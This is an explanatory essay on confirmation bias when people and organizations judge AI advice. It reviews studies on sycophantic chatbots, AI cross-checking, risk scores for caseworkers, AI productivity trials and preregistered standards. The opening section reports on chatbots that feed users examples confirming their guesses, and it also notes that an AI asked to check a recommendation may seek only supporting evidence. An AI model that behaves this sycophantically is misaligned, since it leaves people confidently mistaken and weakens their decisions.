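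An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false, by agreeing with them. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of Wason's number task in which the chatbot GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. The 557 participants started with 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they wrote down their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another three numbers that followed the rule. The researchers randomly varied how it chose those numbers.

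| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, and 11.8% found the rule.

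The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. As in Wason's original task, examples that fitted both the guess and the real rule didn't help people tell the two apart. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. They also became much less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, so the exact change in their confidence is uncertain, but dropouts could hardly explain a gap of 62 points. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer.

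These participants could have been misled without having a confirmation bias of their own. Batista and Griffiths prove that a sycophantic AI would mislead even a perfectly rational user who took its examples for a fair sample of the world. For example, suppose 100 directors each think there is a 70% chance that Alder is the better foundry. The proof assumes that the chance of someone stating an opinion equals their confidence in it, so 70 directors tell the AI that they favor Alder and 30 that they favor Birch. The AI then gives each director a piece of evidence that has an 80% chance of supporting the foundry she named.

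The AI shows evidence for Alder to 62 of the directors (56 of the 70 and 6 of the 30), who become 90% sure that Alder is better. The other 38 see evidence for Birch, and their confidence in Alder drops to 37%. The directors' average confidence in Alder stays at 70% whichever foundry is better, because nothing about the foundries influenced what the AI chose to show. If the AI had drawn its evidence from the foundries' records and Birch had been better, only about 20 directors would have seen evidence for Alder, and the average would have fallen to 48%.

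A single director sees only her own conversation. If she keeps discussing the same opinion with the AI, most of its replies support that opinion and she becomes almost certain of it, although she has learned nothing about either foundry.

### Shared errors, and asking a second AI

Two judges can also make the same mistakes without influencing each other. If Birch's bid overstates its delivery record, the director and the AI may both believe it. Some questions are also harder for everyone. Suppose half of the company's decisions are easy, with the AI always right and the director right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with the AI right 60% of the time and the director 50%. Overall, they are still right 80% and 70% of the time. But when they agree, the AI is now right 86% of the time instead of 90%, and in the hard cases it is right 60% of the time whether or not the director agrees.

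Some managers try to get an independent view by asking another AI. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. They have reason to check, but the value of checking with another AI depends on how often the two make the same mistake, which a survey of leaders can't measure.

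Suppose two AIs are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If both are always right on the same half of the questions, and are right 60% of the time on the rest with independent errors, the figure is 89%. If the second AI always makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure is 80%, the same as for one AI alone.

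Real pairs of AIs probably fall somewhere in between. Models that learned from similar text, or that rely on the same misleading bid, could easily share errors. Agreement between two answers from the same AI should be weaker evidence than agreement between two different AIs, even if the question is reworded. Repeating a question can reveal an unstable answer, as when the customized AI in the physicians' trial sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same case, but an AI that gives the same answer twice may simply be repeating a mistake. An AI asked to check a recommendation may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this possibility by having language models propose sets of three numbers in a version of Wason's task.

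How a manager asks the second AI also affects how much its agreement is worth. If she pastes in the first AI's recommendation and asks whether it is correct, the second AI is in the same position as the one that was given the physicians' diagnoses. If she adds that she agrees with the recommendation, the second AI has two opinions to echo, and its agreement may be very weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

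## Do organizations correct the bias or add to it?

At the pump company, the purchasing director may have to persuade a committee before she can reject the AI's recommendation of Birch. The committee could catch her bias, but its members may have liked Alder for as long as she has, or they may prefer not to argue with her. The company may also add to the bias, because it has several goals by which it can call a decision a success, and people want to defend earlier decisions.

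### When more people look at a recommendation

*The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review before the release of ChatGPT, advises companies to decide in teams so that individual decision-making styles balance out. It describes a study in which 140 senior US executives considered whether to invest in a new technology. All of them read that an AI system had recommended it, yet some would have invested up to 18% more than others, depending on their usual style of making decisions. Skeptics wanted to control the analysis themselves, while delegators were glad to hand the decision over. The article warns that delegators may treat the AI as an insurance policy in case something goes wrong.

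The study tested executives one at a time, so it does not show that teams achieve this balance. The article also does not report what the executives thought of the technology before they saw the advice, or how much they would have invested without the advice. Some of the 18% may reflect a greater willingness to invest.

Teams can balance out their members' errors only if those errors point in different directions. Suppose Birch is the better foundry and five committee members vote. If each member independently has a 70% chance of choosing it, the majority chooses Birch 84% of the time. If years of buying from Alder have lowered each member's chance to 30%, the majority chooses Birch only 16% of the time, so the company would do better to let one member decide alone.

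A committee of fair-minded people can add to one person's bias if that person decides which recommendations the committee reviews. Suppose the director consults her team when the AI contradicts her, as some executives in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey do, but signs welcome recommendations after checking them once herself. If each check again wrongly finds fault with a good recommendation 10% of the time, a good recommendation for Alder survives 90% of the time. A good one for Birch must survive her check and those of four colleagues, which happens only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time, so the company favors Alder even though none of the four colleagues does.

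### Choosing which result to count

In 2004 Disney faced a takeover threat and a weak share price, as it had when Michael Eisner became chief executive. An interviewer asked him why the company shouldn't replace him for the same reasons. Eisner listed the sports network, the theme parks and the cash flow, and said the company's position had never been stronger. Audia and Brion (2006), in *Reluctant to change*, use this exchange to introduce the problem that an organization with several goals can usually find one it has met.

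Having several goals might still help. The behavioral theory of the firm, a 1963 account of business decisions, implies that managers attend to whatever is going wrong, working on the most important goal until they meet it and then turning to the next one in danger. More measures would therefore make a company more alert to failure. Audia and Brion tested this against the opposite idea, that managers attend to the measure that makes them look competent.

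In their experiment, 89 undergraduates played the general manager of a radio station. They read that audience share, the proportion of listeners tuned to the station, was the most important measure of performance, and that analysts and advertisers relied less on how long people listened. Over four years, the station's share had either fallen from 5% to 1% or risen to 9%. Weekly listening time had either fallen from 10 hours to 2 or risen to 18. The students then decided how much of the programming to change, knowing that changes were costly but might help.

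| Average share of programming changed | Listening time fell | Listening time rose |
|---|---|---|
| Audience share fell | 56% | 38% |
| Audience share rose | 31% | 21% |

When audience share had fallen, students changed 18 percentage points less of the programming if listening time had risen. When share had risen, listening time made a difference of 10 points, which was not statistically significant. Audia and Brion conclude that people treated the secondary measure as important only when it made a poor main result look better.

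The figures support this conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. The researchers needed a significant difference between the 18 points and the 10 to show that listening time mattered more in one case than in the other, and they did not find one. They argue that the usual test easily misses such patterns, which may be right, but that leaves the question unresolved. The 18 points could also arise without bias. A station with few listeners who stay for 18 hours a week may have good programs and poor publicity, in which case changing the programs would be the wrong remedy.

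Other results from the experiment fit the researchers' account better. Among students whose station had a low share but a high listening time, 71% said listening time mattered at least as much as share in their own assessment, compared with 50% of the rest. The effect on programming also came mainly from students who had rated themselves well above their peers in a questionnaire several days earlier. In that half of the sample, a high listening time reduced the changes at low-share stations by 25 points, compared with a nonsignificant 8 points in the other half. These comparisons involved only 9 or 12 students per group.

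Audia and Brion then looked for the same pattern in eight US public companies that earned at least three quarters of their revenue from hard disk drives. The data covered 88 company-years, ending in 1999 at the latest. The researchers argue that revenue growth mattered more than profitability in this fast-growing industry. They compared each measure with the company's figure for the previous year. They used the number of new products a company introduced, which averaged 15 a year, as a sign of its willingness to change.

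When revenue growth had dropped, companies whose profitability had improved introduced fewer new products than companies whose profitability had also dropped. Audia and Brion put the gap at 35%, although dividing one rate by the other gives about 30%. When revenue growth had improved, profitability made no clear difference. A larger sample of 26 organizations, including divisions of companies such as HP and IBM, gave a similar result.

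The field study assumes that revenue growth was the companies' main goal and profitability the secondary one. Reversing the two goals gave an estimate of almost the same size (−0.174 instead of −0.178). It was less precise and no longer significant among the eight companies, but it was significant in the larger sample. The data therefore fit a simpler claim, that a company that does well on one of these goals, whichever it is, tends to change less. This is still a correlation, since a company that trims its product range to save money could raise its profits and then launch fewer products even if its executives weren't flattering themselves.

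Neither study involved AI, but a company judging an AI system often has more than two measures to choose from. If the pump company bought its AI to cut costs and costs did not fall, someone can point out that comparing bids now takes an hour instead of a week.

### Revising the standard and defending the decision

In 2012, Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia proposed a broader theory of how people revise their standards in retrospect. A manager who gets a poor result may admit it and look for a remedy, or she may reinterpret it as satisfactory. She can change the priority of her goals, as in the radio experiment. She can also restate a goal in more abstract terms, so that an AI bought to cut purchasing costs by a tenth is described as a step toward modern purchasing. Or she can choose a more favorable comparison, such as a competitor whose AI did worse, or an imagined year without the AI in which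 costs would have risen further.

Their article draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Applied to the pump company, it suggests that some revisions would be easier to catch than others. If the company had written down the goal of a tenth, anyone could see that "modern purchasing" was a different goal. The imagined year without the AI is harder to dismiss because costs might have risen, and a company that kept no comparison can't check.

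Earlier decisions also give people something to defend. In 1976 the organizational researcher Barry Staw reported an experiment in which business students divided research funds between parts of a company. When the part that had received the first round of money did badly, students who had chosen it gave it more in the second round than students who had inherited the choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. It could bias people either against AI advice or toward it. The director who chose Alder six years ago has a reason to resist the AI's case against it, while the executive who bought the AI has a reason to follow its advice and judge it leniently.

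### Evidence for a decision already made

Organizations sometimes decide first and gather the evidence afterwards. In 2010, Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon called this decision-based evidence making. They distinguished it from using evidence to settle a decision, or to inform one alongside experience and negotiation. They thought the practice was sometimes acceptable, since evidence can help explain a sound decision to people who had no part in it. But a board that receives a favorable analysis may be unable to tell whether the analysis came before or after the decision.

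The difference matters because an analysis that someone ordered to support a decision is much weaker evidence. Suppose each analysis of the two bids has an independent 70% chance of favoring the better foundry. The director orders up to five, stops at the first that favors Alder, and sends the board only that one. If Birch is better, she has an 83% chance of getting an analysis that favors Alder. If Alder is better, the chance is almost 100%. A single analysis favoring Alder would have been 2.3 times as likely if Alder were better than if Birch were, but one selected this way is only 1.2 times as likely.

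Before AI, ordering five analyses might have taken months and attracted attention, but a director can now get them in an afternoon. Reruns of the same AI are not fully independent, so she might get a favorable analysis less often than in the example, though she can also reword the question each time.

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March described organizations that gather information without using it in their decisions, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. They explained this partly by noting that people watch for surprises as well as preparing for particular decisions, and that those who request information often do not pay for it. But they also argued that information serves as a symbol. Where people value reasoned choice, a manager who has visibly collected facts appears competent, and her decision appears legitimate.

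An AI's report could serve the same purpose. A delegator who wants protection in case a decision goes wrong only needs to have consulted the AI, not to have learned anything from it. So a company that counts how many of its decisions came with an AI analysis learns little about whether anyone used the analysis to decide.

### How caseworkers treated risk scores

Researchers rarely observe a group as it receives a computer's advice. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided by consensus which to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within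 two years. A statistical model, simpler than the chatbots discussed earlier, calculated the score from 460 items in child welfare and public benefits records.

Teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view. They had no set cutoff, because the county had told them the score did not require any particular action. Their screens showed the percentage of children with each score whom the authorities later removed from their homes, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The teams could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw them do so.

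When the score matched their view, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on. One said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view. Caseworkers set aside scores in the middle of the range, and one called them "useless".

Scores that conflicted with the team's view led to the most discussion, but caseworkers mostly talked about what might be wrong with the score. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to close the report and then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so dividing two by 207 would not give the rate at which scores changed decisions.

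Some of the caseworkers' reasons for dismissing a score were sound, but others rested on mistakes about the model.

| Caseworkers' reason | Was it sound? |
|---|---|
| The score ignores an injury or crisis in the current report | Yes. The model used only earlier records. |
| The family is already in contact with a social worker | Yes, as a reason not to open a new investigation. It does not show that the predicted risk is wrong. |
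| The score reflects a parent's criminal record | No. The model did not use parents' criminal records. |
| The score is high "probably because of the alcohol" | This was a guess. Allegations in the current report could not have raised the score, though earlier records might have. |
| The problems behind a score of 19 "are from the past" | Only partly. Past problems can still predict future ones. |

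*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) reports that the developers had checked the model's predictions against separate data on children referred for severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents. A caseworker who dismissed a family's history therefore needed a reason to think it was misleading in that particular case.

The first objection in the table, that the score ignores the current allegations, is correct, but it applies equally to low scores that supported closing a report and high scores that opposed it. Caseworkers could therefore give a true reason for dismissing a score and still be biased, if they applied that reason only to scores they disagreed with. They had already reached a decision without the score and spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, so criticizing a score that agreed with them might have wasted time, but that does not justify taking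 reassurance from it.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions, and take this to confirm that the scores rarely changed minds. But if the teams and the model had been assessing the same risk, their conclusions would have been linked even if nobody had looked at the score. The teams may have been judging something other than what the model predicted, since a report can need an investigation even if the authorities are unlikely to remove the child. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the odds of an investigation triple between the lowest score and the highest.

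The transcripts do not include what later happened to the children, so we cannot tell from them whether the teams were right to keep their decisions. Other research suggests that people can improve on an algorithm. After a trial with hundreds of child protection workers, Grimon and Mills (2025) concluded in *Better Together?* that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions both more efficient and more equitable. They note that people may have information the algorithm lacks.

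Scores can also change decisions for the better. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) describe a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had access to a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Little changed for children at lower risk. The supervisors received the score with the case records, while the teams in Douglas County saw it after reaching an initial view. Perhaps the score had more influence in Northampton because nobody had to reverse a group decision, but the trials differed in other ways.

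Hierarchy gave the score some influence even in Douglas County. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a report's score would lead a supervisor to overturn their decision to close it. Eiermann and colleagues also cite the county's larger trial, in which caseworkers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. A caseworker who closes a report with a score of 20 may have to explain herself if someone later harms the child. Fear of blame can make people follow a score they would otherwise explain away, whether or not the score is right.

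### AI pilots without a baseline

Organizations also have to judge whether an AI tool is worth keeping. A simple way is to run a pilot and ask participants whether the tool helped. But to know how much it helped, a company needs a baseline, a measurement of how the same kind of work goes without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that participants' impressions can be unreliable. They ran their trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

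| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A company that relied on the programmers' impressions would have concluded that the AI saved a fifth of their time, when it added almost that much. The programmers themselves supplied the data that showed this, by reporting how long they spent on each task. But they did each task either with AI or without it, so they could not see how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment made it possible to compare the two groups of tasks.

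The programmers' estimates afterwards were close to their forecasts, as we would expect if they interpreted their experience to fit what they already believed. But they could have made the same mistake without confirmation bias, for instance if AI made the work feel easier. The measured slowdown was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

A baseline is of little use if the company measures the wrong thing. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted lines of code or code submissions. AI can raise these numbers by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces, even if programmers achieve no more. A company that waits until after the pilot to choose its measure can pick one of these and call the pilot a success.

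The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, not necessarily to AI today. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and by an estimated 4% among the 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more).

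METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers did not want to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI. A company that postpones its measurements could face the same problem, because once its staff depend on the AI, few will agree to work without it for a comparison.

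Self-reports from 2026 also depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. This gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building a dashboard that matters little to a project. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how far the programmers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit.

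More recent evidence suggests that AI can speed up work considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

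Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and choosing the measure beforehand. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This is evidence that the newer model helps more, but because everyone used AI, it does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

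## Does fixing the standard in advance reduce the bias?

Fixing a standard in advance probably does reduce confirmation bias, but most of the evidence comes from studies of people judging drugs, research papers or applicants. None of the studies discussed here randomly gave some reviewers of AI advice a standard in advance and others none. The closest is a field experiment in which everyone used the same written criteria, so it shows how people use a standard but not what they would have done without one.

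### Heart trials before and after registration

In a clinical trial, the standard is the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. The primary outcome might be deaths over five years, even if the trial also records strokes, blood pressure and other measures. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever measure favors the treatment. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having them publish their choice, with a date, before they know the results. Since 2000, they have been able to do this on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

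*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
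| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to pick that measure afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. The range depends on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve.

Some of those other benefits may have been real, but a trial with enough measures will show a few by chance. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one measure. With ten independent measures, it has a 22% chance of looking beneficial on at least one. The pump company would run the same risk if it tried its AI for a year and then searched ten measures for one that had improved.

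Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, because two other changes may have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Tougher comparisons do not explain the fall, since the later trials used a placebo for comparison about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%). Industry money probably doesn't either, since companies contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably prefer favorable results.

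The kind of outcome changed as well. By a rough count of the listed trials, 16 of the 30 early trials judged success by a measurement such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can usually change these measurements more easily than it can prevent deaths. But the change in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because among trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

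Eighteen of the later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many of the researchers probably registered their outcomes partway through rather than before the trials began.

The heart trials apply more to judging whether an AI tool is worth keeping than to judging a single recommendation, because a director reviewing the AI's choice of Birch has no results yet to pick from.

### Deciding before the results are in

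Some psychology journals publish registered reports, for which researchers submit their hypothesis and methods for peer review and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

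In a registered report, the researchers can't quietly change their hypothesis or try one analysis after another until one supports it, and the journal can't reject the paper because the result is disappointing. Scheel and colleagues consider one or both of these restrictions a plausible explanation for the gap.

In principle, journals' preference for positive results could alone explain why so many published results are positive. If 44% of psychology studies supported their hypothesis, and journals published all of those but only about 3% of the rest, 96% of published results would be positive even if no researcher had distorted their results.

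Researchers also chose which format to use, and those who doubted a hypothesis or wanted to recheck someone else's finding may have been more likely to submit a registered report. That would lower the share of positive results for reasons unrelated to bias. The effect of preregistration alone, where journals still choose papers after seeing the results, is less certain. Some comparisons in psychology found that it lowers the share of positive results, and others did not.

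Fewer positive results do not necessarily mean more correct ones, since a standard that nothing could pass would also reduce the number of positive results. A company that accepts fewer AI recommendations after adopting a standard does not yet know whether its decisions have improved.

In the supplier case, the committee has the journal's role. Suppose Birch meets the director's standard, but the committee can still turn Birch down because it dislikes the result. The standard then restricts the director but not the people who make the decision. To copy registered reports, the committee would have to agree beforehand to accept whichever foundry the standard favored.

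### Standards that people change anyway

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well researchers had kept to their plans in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan made before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

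The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the guidelines, not counting changes the researchers had disclosed. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none.

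Changes to the primary outcome matter most because it determines whether a treatment counts as a success. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29 to 37% had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the earlier checks did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so hidden changes may be less common than this estimate suggests. Not every change is self-serving. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favored statistically significant results in half the trials, though the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate.

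A seemingly minor change to the standard can affect the verdict. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and liver medicine (27%) had a major discrepancy, most often because the researchers had measured the outcome at a different time than they had registered. The pump company could do the same by promising to judge Birch on a full year of deliveries and then stopping after six good months. Researchers may also rarely explain such changes. Among 466 publications from malaria trials, *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found 124 whose primary outcomes did not match the registered ones at all, but only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

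One possible remedy is to show reviewers the original plan. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this at 13 medical journals in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*. For some manuscripts, peer reviewers received a sheet listing the primary outcomes the researchers had registered, which editors could also see. Of the papers later published, 40% of those reviewed with the sheet matched a clear outcome registered before the trial began, compared with 38% of those reviewed without it. The estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that the sheet helped.

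The sheet could not have fixed 56 of the 173 published papers, because the researchers had registered those trials late or not at all, leaving no prior standard for the results to match. Of the other 117 papers, 67 (57%) matched their standard. Jones and colleagues tested only whether supplying the information helps. A journal might do better if it made someone compare each paper with its registration and refused papers with unexplained changes. For the pump company, attaching the written standard to the AI's recommendation may likewise achieve little unless someone is responsible for checking that the director used it.

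### Rules for choosing applicants

Heart trials and psychology papers can show only that results changed along with the rules. But in their contest to reduce favoritism toward attractive applicants, Roy and colleagues randomly assigned people to use different rules or none. Participants judged 64 applications to an imaginary honor society and had to accept about half. Each application included a photo, two grade averages, an interview score and a rating of the recommendation letters. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified according to a fixed formula, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as favoritism.

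Some of the methods supplied a rule, and others asked participants to write their own before they began. The table shows results from the second round of the contest, with about 400 people in each group. Favoritism is the difference in how strict participants were with less attractive and more attractive applicants, and zero means no favoritism.

| Rule | Written by | Correct decisions | Favoritism |
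|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Meets two of three cutoffs | Researchers | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Above average on all four qualifications combined | Researchers | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Cutoffs for science grades and interview, with some exceptions | Researchers | 64.5% | 0.00 |
| Own rule, after estimating the average scores | Participants | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Own cutoffs, after seeing the range of scores | Participants | 66.7% | 0.10 |
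| Own rule, using only the most important qualification | Participants | 65.0% | 0.06 |

Two of the rules supplied in advance made decisions about applicants both fairer and more accurate. They also helped in later rounds, which included political favoritism and people with hiring experience. The third rule removed almost all favoritism but made decisions less accurate than they were with no rule.

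Writing their own rules did not make participants more accurate. The rule based on estimated averages reduced favoritism in both rounds, while the one based on the range of scores reduced it only in the first. Another group set a minimum for each qualification in the first round, which had no clear effect on favoritism or accuracy. These results are less encouraging than those of the small police chief experiment, where committing to criteria removed men's preference for the male applicant.

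All three supplied rules came with practice and feedback, so some of their success may be due to training. The accuracy scores also depended on a formula that defined who was qualified, and the pump company has no such formula for foundries. The results therefore don't justify concluding that a company should never let its reviewers write the standard. They are still the best evidence here that a rule fixed beforehand can change decisions, because the rules were assigned at random.

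Structured interviews are a similar remedy in hiring. Interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers on a scale set beforehand. Personnel psychologists generally find that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. But structured interviews standardize the questions as well as the scoring, so their success can't be credited to the scale alone. To copy them, the pump company would have to collect the same information about Alder and Birch and judge both by the same criteria.

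*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether objective credentials make real employers treat applicants more equally. In 2016 and 2017, the researchers sent 36,880 applications from invented college graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements, randomly varying the names and qualifications.

In more routine occupations, where employers can rely more on tests and certificates, white men were about two percentage points more likely than other applicants to hear back. An internship in sales and client work reduced this advantage by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills reduced it by 3.7. Either reduction would be enough to eliminate the advantage, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In occupations where hiring depends more on personal judgment, such as management, the same credentials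 did not reduce the advantage.

Good evidence may therefore do little to change a prior judgment unless the decision-maker has to count it. Even if the AI shows the director excellent delivery figures for Birch, they might not affect her decision if she is free to choose the foundry she trusts.

However, Braun and colleagues used data about each occupation's tasks to infer how much it relies on personal judgment, and did not observe any employer's criteria. Chance determined which applicants had the credentials, but not which occupations used structured criteria, and management jobs differ from routine ones in many other ways. They found smaller gaps in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certificates or background checks, which supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

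### A fixed rubric for AI advice

MIT Solve, a platform that funds social entrepreneurs, screens competition entries with a written rubric. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment on 48 entries to the platform's 2024 health equity competition. The 72 experts and 156 community screeners all used the same rubric to decide which entries should advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each entry, or that recommendation with written reasons.

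The rubric contained objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts, and subjective ones, which depended on their own opinion. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had the AI's advice. When the AI recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference when the criterion was objective. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

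A likely reason is that a subjective criterion gives reviewers little to check, so a fluent explanation can persuade them instead. The pump company's director can consult shipping logs to see whether a foundry delivered 95% of its orders on time. To judge whether the foundry would be a good partner, the director may rely on a persuasive paragraph from the AI, even though the company wrote down both criteria in advance. Similarly, workers in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had written rules on their screens but missed most of the errors that they could recognize only by understanding the rules.

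Following the AI because it sounds convincing is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias. Lane and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with the AI's advice, not with opinions the screeners had recorded beforehand, so the results don't show whether screeners found the AI's reasons more convincing when they already agreed. The entries also had no correct verdict to score decisions against, so some of the extra 12 points could come from good advice that screeners would otherwise have missed.

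The researchers also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if it had given reasons. The clicks alone can't show whether these screeners looked harder and found mistakes, or disagreed first and then looked for grounds to reject the advice. The second would be asymmetric scrutiny despite the fixed rubric.

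Everyone in the experiment had the rubric, so the results don't show whether the rubric reduced either bias. They do suggest that a company shouldn't expect every criterion in a standard to protect equally well against bias, and should be most careful with criteria that reviewers can judge only by opinion.

### Writing the standard to get the answer

A standard set in advance can still reflect the reviewer's prior judgment. Kaplan and Irvin raise the possibility that drug companies design trials to show that their products work, while the institute funds trials when the answer is uncertain. A company could design a trial to show that its product works and still register every outcome on time.

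The purchasing director has probably read both foundries' bids before she runs the AI. If she suspects that it will choose Birch for its price, she can fix every part of the standard before seeing its recommendation and still favor Alder. With weights of 30% on price, 50% on delivery and 20% on quality, Alder wins by 79 to 77.

She may sincerely believe in these weights, and she may be right. Fixing them in advance stops her from changing them in response to the AI's answer, but it can't show whether they were sensible. Keeping the same weights for later contracts does impose some discipline, because next year they may favor a foundry she dislikes.

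## How can a standard be fixed before anyone has seen the outputs?

The pump company can fix its standard in advance only if it knows what it wants, and people often find that out by looking at examples. The purchasing director may not realize that she cares how a foundry packs its castings until she reads a bid that offers to ship them loose. If she had to finish her criteria before reading any bids, she would then have to ignore a real problem or break her own rule. Two studies of people grading AI outputs suggest that graders often discover their criteria this way.

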